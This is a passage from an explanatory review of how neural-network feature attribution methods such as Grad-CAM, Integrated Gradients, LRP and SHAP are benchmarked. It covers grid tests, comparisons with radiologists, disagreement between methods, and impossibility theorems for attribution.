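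In the ordinary version of the test, the network processes the whole grid, so a second dog can raise the score for the first dog's breed, and attribution on the second dog may be correct. In the disconnected version, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other three photographs can't influence that classifier's output, so any attribution they receive is an error. Rao and colleagues put the same class in two opposite corners to see whether a method marks everything that looks like the class.

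| Method | Ordinary grid, scores for pixels | Ordinary grid, scores at the last convolutional layer | Disconnected grid, at the method's usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Poor | Good | Almost perfect |
| Gradient × input | Poor | Good | Almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Also marks the disconnected photograph of the same class |

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradients. Suppose a feature map has one cell per photograph and an activation of 2 in the two corners that show the class. The gradient is 1 in the connected corner and 0 in the other three cells, so the average is 0.25 and Grad-CAM gives both corners 0.5. LayerCAM, which skips the averaging, gives the connected corner 2 and the other 0. It also avoided the error in the experiments.

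Integrated Gradients scores almost perfectly on the disconnected grid because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. This rules out one kind of error but doesn't show that the method ranks pixels correctly within the connected photograph. Rao and colleagues say that their test can't check this for any method.

On the ordinary grid, the layer mattered more than the method. Pixel scores from Integrated Gradients fell outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did badly at early layers. Many comparisons apply Grad-CAM at the last layer but Integrated Gradients at the pixels, which makes Grad-CAM's task easier because it has to explain only the end of the network.

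*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, found the same pattern in seven convolutional networks. It also tested LRP, which located the correct photograph well at every layer with a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Part of this advantage comes from the localisation score, which ignores negative attributions. Other LRP rules gave very different results.

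Blurring helped here as well. On VGG11, blurred Integrated Gradients scores for pixels located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. Blurring lets nearby positive and negative scores cancel, so sums over regions may be more reliable than scores for single pixels. But blurring didn't consistently help gradient × input in networks with batch normalisation.

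### Comparison with radiologists

A benchmark on chest X-rays compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on test images from 500 patients. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping its brightest part, then measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also recorded how often the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the first two radiologists' outline.

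Grad-CAM on the classifier DenseNet121 generally did best. On average, though, its overlap with the experts' outlines was 24.0% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outlines 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower. Findings that were small or had complicated shapes were the hardest. A Grad-CAM grid of 14 × 14 cells, stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, is too coarse to trace a thin tube or a small lesion. But Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly higher than the radiologists' for two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces. The experts' outlines were also an imprecise standard, since the radiologists' best average overlap with them, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72.

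These results matter to a doctor who wants a heatmap to point to the problem, whatever their cause, but they are much weaker evidence about faithfulness. A poor overlap can mean that the classifier used the right region and the heatmap missed it, or that the classifier used something else and the heatmap correctly showed this. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the classifier scored 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the heatmap's overlap was only 0.163. The classifier may have used clues elsewhere in the image, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse, and the outlines alone aren't enough to tell which. Hiding the device and measuring the change in the output would help.

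Conversely, a method that highlights whatever looks like a lesion would agree with radiologists even if the classifier relied on a hospital tag. The benchmark also averaged its heatmaps over several networks, which makes them better at locating lesions but less informative about any single network.

### A benchmark of twenty measures

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attribution methods using 20 measures, on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 7,560 combinations of method, measure, network and dataset. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, and the table shows how some methods ranked on photographs by three of those. ROAD is a variant of ROAR that fills in the removed pixels differently to reduce misleading clues.

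| Method | Rank on insertion | Rank on deletion | Rank on ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Plain gradient | 15 | 9 | 13 |

DeepLIFT ranks above almost every other method on deletion but near the bottom on ROAD, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could reach a very different conclusion about it depending on which it chose. Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. For DeepLIFT and gradient × input, they did in only about 27% of cases. Gevaert and colleagues had already found that different measures seem to capture different properties, although most are presented as tests of accuracy.

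Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, because it consistently ranked near the top for faithfulness and for stability under small changes to the input. Grad-CAM was average for faithfulness on photographs but did very badly on three-dimensional scans. SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which combine attributions from noisy copies of the input, brought no substantial gain in faithfulness. This contradicts Hooker and colleagues, who found a large improvement for VarGrad. Their benchmark, ROAR, favors smooth, connected regions, which may account for part of the difference. They had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects.

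LATEC ranks methods against each other, so a method can come first without being faithful. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) suggests a way to check the measures themselves. It adds three dummy heatmaps, made with an edge detector, a central blob and random numbers, and looks at where each measure ranks them. If a measure ranks the edge detector above real attribution methods, it is scoring something other than information about the network.

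### Tuning a heatmap to the test

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows the effect of choosing a method's settings to suit one measure. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players, one following positive contributions and the other negative ones. One version of the game reproduces an existing LRP rule, and adjustable settings make the heatmap sharper or more diffuse. The table gives some of the results for a vision transformer on 565 photographs. The first measure is the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. The second is the area under a deletion curve for the first 20% of removals, where lower is better.

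| Method | Share inside the object | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game method, standard settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Game method, tuned to locate objects | 0.711 | 7.48 |

Tuning moved the game method from below SmoothGrad to first place at locating objects, but worsened its deletion result. Sharper maps put more of their attribution on the object and may leave out background that the network also used. The tuned maps were also much more sensitive to small changes in the input. Tuning the settings for faithfulness instead lowered the deletion area to 6.78, but AttnLRP still did better.

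In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to do well on insertion and deletion. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that predicts a heatmap from the classifier's internal activations. During training, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking to keep the classifier's original answer as probable as possible.

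They scored nine methods on 1,000 photographs by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, Grad-CAM++ 0.390, Integrated Gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16. There the winner was RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results. The scores also depended on what replaced the missing pixels, as these results for one classifier, ConvNeXt, show:

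| Method | Black | Blur | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The methods rank in the same order, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with black as the replacement to 0.063 with blur. Training used all three replacements, so none of these columns is an independent test.

Once a method has trained on a measure, a high score on it mainly shows that the training worked. Ra-NEM's heatmaps do describe real behaviour of the classifier, since they identify pixels that preserve its answer when the rest are missing. But the classifier may behave differently on heavily damaged images than on the complete photograph, and the training rewards any ranking that exploits the difference. Møller and colleagues therefore ran other checks. Ra-NEM was the most stable of the nine methods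 when they added noise to the input, and its heatmaps changed when they randomised the classifier's weights. They also had to remove less of the image to change the predicted class with Ra-NEM than with RISE or Integrated Gradients, but this is another test that removes pixels by painting them black. They don't report tests with a disconnected grid or a planted shortcut, either of which would be more independent.

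### Conclusions that survive a change of measure

The clearest result is that the plain gradient is a poor guide to how the output changes when an input is removed. It did worse than random pixels in ROAR, came last in the comparison by Møller and colleagues and in both columns of the vision transformer table, and gave high scores to genes whose replacement barely affected the tumour classifier. These tests differ in their data, networks and ways of removing features, so a flaw common to all of them is unlikely to explain the gradient's poor results.

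The case for Expected Gradients is weaker than LATEC suggests. Klein and colleagues treat it as the same method as Gradient SHAP, which scored 0.343 in tests by Møller and colleagues, slightly below the 0.374 of ordinary Integrated Gradients. The choice of baselines, networks or measures could explain the reversal, but averaging over baselines evidently doesn't always help.

The ranking of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients also changes with the benchmark. Grad-CAM does better when the measure rewards connected regions, as ROAR and agreement with radiologists do. Integrated Gradients does better on the disconnected grid, where Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions causes a definite error. LRP ranked near the bottom in LATEC but did very well on the grids and on the vision transformer, with different rules each time. A benchmark result for LRP therefore applies only to the rules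 tested, just as a result for Grad-CAM applies only to the layer tested.

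## Why do methods disagree, and what can their scores not show?

Benchmarks differ on which attribution method is best, and the methods often give contradictory results for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution at work. One had seen one method score a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan and another score it as a reason not to. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

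### How Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They instead compare which features rank highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of disagreement on these comparisons.

Suppose method A scores four facts about a defendant as age −5, prior offences +4, time in jail +3 and sex +1. Method B gives age +4, time in jail +3, prior offences +2 and sex +1. Ranking the features by the size of their scores gives these results:

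| Measure | What it counts | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that both methods list | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings of all four features | 0.8 |
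| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations can therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. One of their models used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score, would rate that person likely to reoffend. For this model, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second.

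This is the difference between sensitivity and contribution, which ranked the inputs to 3a + b in opposite orders. The same disagreement appeared for logistic regression, which applies a single weighted sum, so the complexity of neural networks can't fully explain it.

Methods disagreed more when there were more features. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. These are different pairs of methods, so feature size may not explain the whole gap, but the gap fits the earlier finding that blurring heatmaps makes methods agree more.

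### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data.

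Fourteen participants had seen methods disagree in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or whichever was easiest to implement. Five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The numbers are small, but choosing by intuition is a problem if the purpose is to find shortcuts, because an explanation that exposes a shortcut will look wrong to someone who doesn't expect the shortcut.

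Some researchers want to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different attribution methods give similar answers, and makes the amount of disagreement adjustable. This spares users a confusing choice, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) supports the view that disagreement is instead a source of insight into the model. Disagreement offers insight when the user knows what each method measures. For example, if Integrated Gradients gives a feature a high score but the gradient gives it zero, the feature has probably already had its full effect.

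### The choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to five choices that users rarely see: the baseline, the path, the rule for passing relevance back through the layers, the set of altered inputs that a method such as LIME samples, and the value function, which defines what the model would output given only some of the features.

Suppose a model computes f = a, and a second feature b always equals a in the data. Both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, the output is 1, and Shapley values divide the 0.5 difference from the average between a and b. The split depends on how the calculation handles an unknown a. If it replaces a with a random value from the data, b has no effect, so a gets 0.5 and b gets 0. If it infers a from the known features, knowing b is as good as knowing a, so each gets 0.25.

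The first answer describes the model's calculation, and the second also describes the data. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that dependencies in the data can cause disagreement even when the model has no interactions between features. Its method searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree, so that users know where the choice of explanation matters.

People can also read the same scores in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) lists three: as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the most important features. Suppose removing three features one at a time lowers the output by 10, 9 and 1. Scores of 9, 10 and 1 are close to those amounts but reverse the order of the top two features, while scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank all three correctly but are poor predictions of the amounts. Both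 sets identify the correct top two. Which set is more faithful depends on what the user needs the scores for, so more careful measurement alone can't settle it.

Stricter axioms would narrow the range of possible attributions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. But several popular methods break at least one of those axioms, and users can still choose different baselines.

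### A stability ranking that depends on the method

Disagreement can also affect conclusions about whole networks. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. All three scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

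Elangovan and Ting started with networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained only the final layer on X-rays for ten rounds, then all the layers for another ten. They compared each network's heatmaps after round 8 with those after round 19. For each image, they kept the area where each rescaled heatmap exceeded 0.2, then divided the area shared by the two heatmaps by the total area they covered. A value of 1 means the highlighted area stayed the same.

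Of the 3,354 test images, they used only the 2,430 that all three networks classified correctly both times, so a change in a heatmap could not be due to a network correcting a mistake.

| Network | Accuracy | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks as the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 ranks last with both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a network's explanations are stable should name the attribution method.

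The reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. Tuberculosis makes up only 4% of the test images but gets 53% of the weight in the averages, and it is the class where InceptionV3 has its largest lead under LayerCAM. Weighting the five classes equally reduces InceptionV3's average lead from 0.078 to 0.032, and in the paper's image-by-image comparison the lead is 0.019. The ranking of the two networks reverses only for pneumonia.

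InceptionV3's overlap depends on the method much more than DenseNet201's does. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's falls only from 0.825 to 0.818.

InceptionV3's drop is also puzzling, because the standard network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, where LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ should give almost identical heatmaps. If Elangovan and Ting kept that ending, the difference may come from software details rather than from what the two methods are meant to measure. That would still support their advice to specify the method, but not their suggestion that InceptionV3's parallel pathways cause the drop.

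### Three replies to Elangovan and Ting

Elangovan and Ting argue that a single well-chosen method isn't enough, because there are no agreed criteria for choosing it and stability under one method doesn't guarantee stability under another.

Another objection is that changing explanations don't matter if the predictions stay accurate. They reply that clinicians and regulators want explanations they can trust, and that shifting heatmaps undermine that trust even when the diagnosis is right. This reply is less convincing because all the layers changed between the two measurements, so a faithful heatmap might have had to change too.

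The last objection is that the methods measure different things, so disagreement is expected and informative. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, and argue that this is why one method can't support a general claim about stability. They add that a hospital still needs to know which result to act on. Their experiment can't determine this because it measures consistency, not whether either heatmap is correct.

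The study tested two closely related methods on one task and three convolutional networks, and it doesn't report repeated training runs. The results might differ with Integrated Gradients, LIME or a vision transformer. Still, little further evidence is needed for its proposal that a medical device's approval should name the attribution method used, and that switching to another method should require new tests.

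### Shifting the inputs

Two networks can give the same predictions for the same pictures and still get different attributions because they encode the pictures differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network that read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a second version for values from −1 to 0. The weights stayed the same, and a change to the constants in the first layer cancelled the shift:

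b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here w is a neuron's weights, m is the shift added to the inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are the old and new constants. Suppose the original network takes a single pixel x and computes 2x + 1. Subtracting 1 from the input makes the new constant 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3, so the new network computes 2x + 3 from the shifted input.

| Pixel | Original input | Original output | Gradient × input | Shifted input | New output | Gradient × input |
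|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The outputs and the gradient of 2 are the same, but gradient × input now scores the black pixel instead of the white one. On a picture of a digit, the heatmap would move from the digit to its background.

Integrated Gradients attributions also change if the baseline is a vector of zeros, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. They stay the same if the baseline is the darkest value in each encoding. However, Kindermans and colleagues found shifts that vary by pixel and make a uniform black baseline fail. Shifting the baseline by the same amount as the input would fix this, since Integrated Gradients depends on the difference between them.

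They treat the result as evidence that these methods are unreliable. It may be fairer to say that an input of zero can stand for different pictures in different models. Anyone comparing two models should check that the baseline stands for the same picture in both, especially if their developers prepared the images differently.

### Shifting the logits

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore changes each logit's gradient without changing the probabilities.

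Suppose one network has a "dog" logit of 3a and a "cat" logit of a. Another adds 5b to both. At a = 1 and b = 1:

| Quantity | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" logit | 3 | 8 |
| "Cat" logit | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "dog" logit for a and b | 3, 0 | 3, 5 |
| Gradient of "dog" minus "cat" for a and b | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

In the second network, b is the more important input to the "dog" logit, but it can't affect which class the network chooses. Attributing the difference between the two logits removes the problem, because 5b cancels. With more than two classes, one can subtract the average of all the logits from the one being explained, which has the same effect as the correction Shrikumar and colleagues recommend for DeepLIFT.

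Attributing the probability also avoids the ambiguity, but its gradient is close to zero when the network is very confident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) finds that logit gradients can differ greatly between two models that behave identically near a given input.

The logit shift also affects deletion tests. Setting b to zero in the second network lowers the "dog" logit by 5 but leaves the probability at 0.88. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy when removing pixels, not only the change in the logit.

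They suggest that logit gradients look sensible because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, even though nobody trained them to. When they trained networks to make this hidden model more accurate, the gradient maps became clearer and did better in tests. If they are right, a clear outline of a dog may partly show what the network has learned about how dogs look, rather than how it tells dogs from cats.

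All these examples happen without anyone trying to mislead, but people can also deliberately change heatmaps while leaving a model's predictions nearly the same.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Even with a fixed encoding, output and baseline, an attribution may not answer the question a user has in mind. Take two models with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

| Quantity | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
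|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at x = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Completeness forces both attributions to be 1, because x is the only input and each function's output rises by 1. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. If x were an applicant's income and the output the chance of getting a loan, income would get the same positive score in both cases, even though earning slightly more would help the applicant under f and hurt them under g.

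No way of reading the score can help a user tell f from g. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "increasing" with probability p. The user is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and guessed.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies to every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. "Linear" here means just that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

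The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The inputs can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition for a bright pixel.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for any behaviour that itself consists of straight-line pieces.

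Under these assumptions, a model with any given behaviour near the input can have any number as its attribution. For example, let h fall in a straight line from 5 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, and then equal x. Near x = 1, h behaves exactly like f, but its attribution is 1 − 5 = −4.

It follows that no test based only on the attribution can reliably separate two local behaviours. For any such test,

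specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among models with the other behaviour. Random guessing is enough to make the two add up to 1.

### What the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks:

- Local sensitivity: does a slight change in a feature affect the output?
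- Recourse: would increasing or decreasing the feature raise the output more?
- Spurious features: does the output respond at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

The plain gradient is the slope at the input, so it can show how the output responds to small enough changes in the input. Integrated Gradients scores are not guaranteed to show this, because they also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline.

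This is consistent with the deletion tests, where the gradient was usually the worst method, because those tests remove features altogether, while recourse and local sensitivity concern smaller changes. In the example above, the attribution of 1 correctly gives the effect of resetting x to the baseline in both models, but only the gradient shows what happens when x rises slightly.

The guarantee is about the worst case, and an ordinary trained network might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways. They proved that, for certain baselines and a simple family of curves with one coefficient drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. To find the right answers for these networks, they varied single features by up to 10% of their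 range.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all these experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on images. The image test was demanding because it evaluated single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap. Sums over regions could still be more useful.

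Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that, without further assumptions, scores satisfying completeness and linearity can't be used to infer how the model behaves near the input. Later papers sometimes describe this result inaccurately. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says the theorem proves that the two properties can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both.

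Other results also imply that no one method suits every purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju, often called a no-free-lunch theorem, that any method which approximates the model around an input fails in some neighbourhood. They also cite work by Hidde Fokkema and others showing that attributions which change smoothly with the input can lead to wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the right advice switches direction.

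### Ways around the theorem

One response is to use a score only for what it measures. Integrated Gradients gives one measure of how much a patch contributes to the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a black one. Finding out what would happen if the patch were slightly brighter requires a gradient or a direct test.

Another approach is to restrict the models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common explanations are uninformative if the model could be almost any function, but that some become informative for simpler functions. Gradients are informative when the function's slope and curvature are both limited, and SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees.

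The earlier example shows why curvature matters. The slope of g is −1 at x = 1, and it changes by 4 for each unit of x. From these two numbers alone, a user can be sure that g falls as x increases from at least 0.75 to 1.25. Without a limit on the curvature, the slope at one point would not guarantee that g falls over any fixed distance.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* conjectures that such explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. If so, explanations of large networks would probably not meet this strict requirement, but they could still be useful for many inputs or for suggesting what to test.

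The most direct response is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this works for spurious features if the output can't change too abruptly. For one feature, n random tests detect a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is how far the feature can move, and L is the greatest possible steepness. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each test has a 40% chance of revealing the effect. Five tests therefore detect it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and never give a false positive.

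The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. That is practical for a small classifier but could take a lot of compute for a large language model. Using a heatmap to choose which regions to change first can reduce the number of runs, but the search will then miss whatever the heatmap misses.

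### Features that carry the same information

A profile usually ranks features, and the ranking can be ambiguous even when each attribution is correct. Caraker and colleagues consider whether a ranking is faithful (it matches the model), stable (retraining doesn't change it) and complete (it orders every pair of features). This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom of Integrated Gradients.

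In the earlier case, a and b always match in the training data, so one training run can produce f = a and another f = b. A faithful ranking must put a first for the first model and b first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave a and b tied, so no ranking can have all three properties. Caraker and colleagues proved this in the proof checker Lean for any case where training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders.

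They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which makes a and b tie. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% produced unstable rankings. The survey used boosted decision trees, so the figure may not apply to neural networks.

As with heatmaps, averaging over models suits someone studying the data but not someone auditing one model. Giving up stability costs the auditor nothing.

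Scoring groups of features can also help, because separate scores can't fully describe how features interact, as in min(a, b). *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. However, a group score can't show what each member of the group does.

A high score also doesn't mean that a feature is related to what the model predicts. Suppose one column of a dataset records people's weight with their clothes on, and another records the weight of the clothes. A model can find body weight by subtracting the second from the first, so it relies on the clothes column even if the weight of the clothes is unrelated to body weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and the gradient among the methods that give such columns importance,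 and treats this as a defect. The scores are correct as a description of the model, because changing the clothes column changes the output, but a scientist would be wrong to read them as a list of things associated with body weight.

Finally, a heatmap can show where the important information is but not what it is. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart recordings, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, the bump that follows each heartbeat's main spike. The network might be using the wave's height, shape or timing, which can mean different things to a cardiologist. Changing the height while keeping the timing fixed, and then doing the reverse, would help separate these possibilities.
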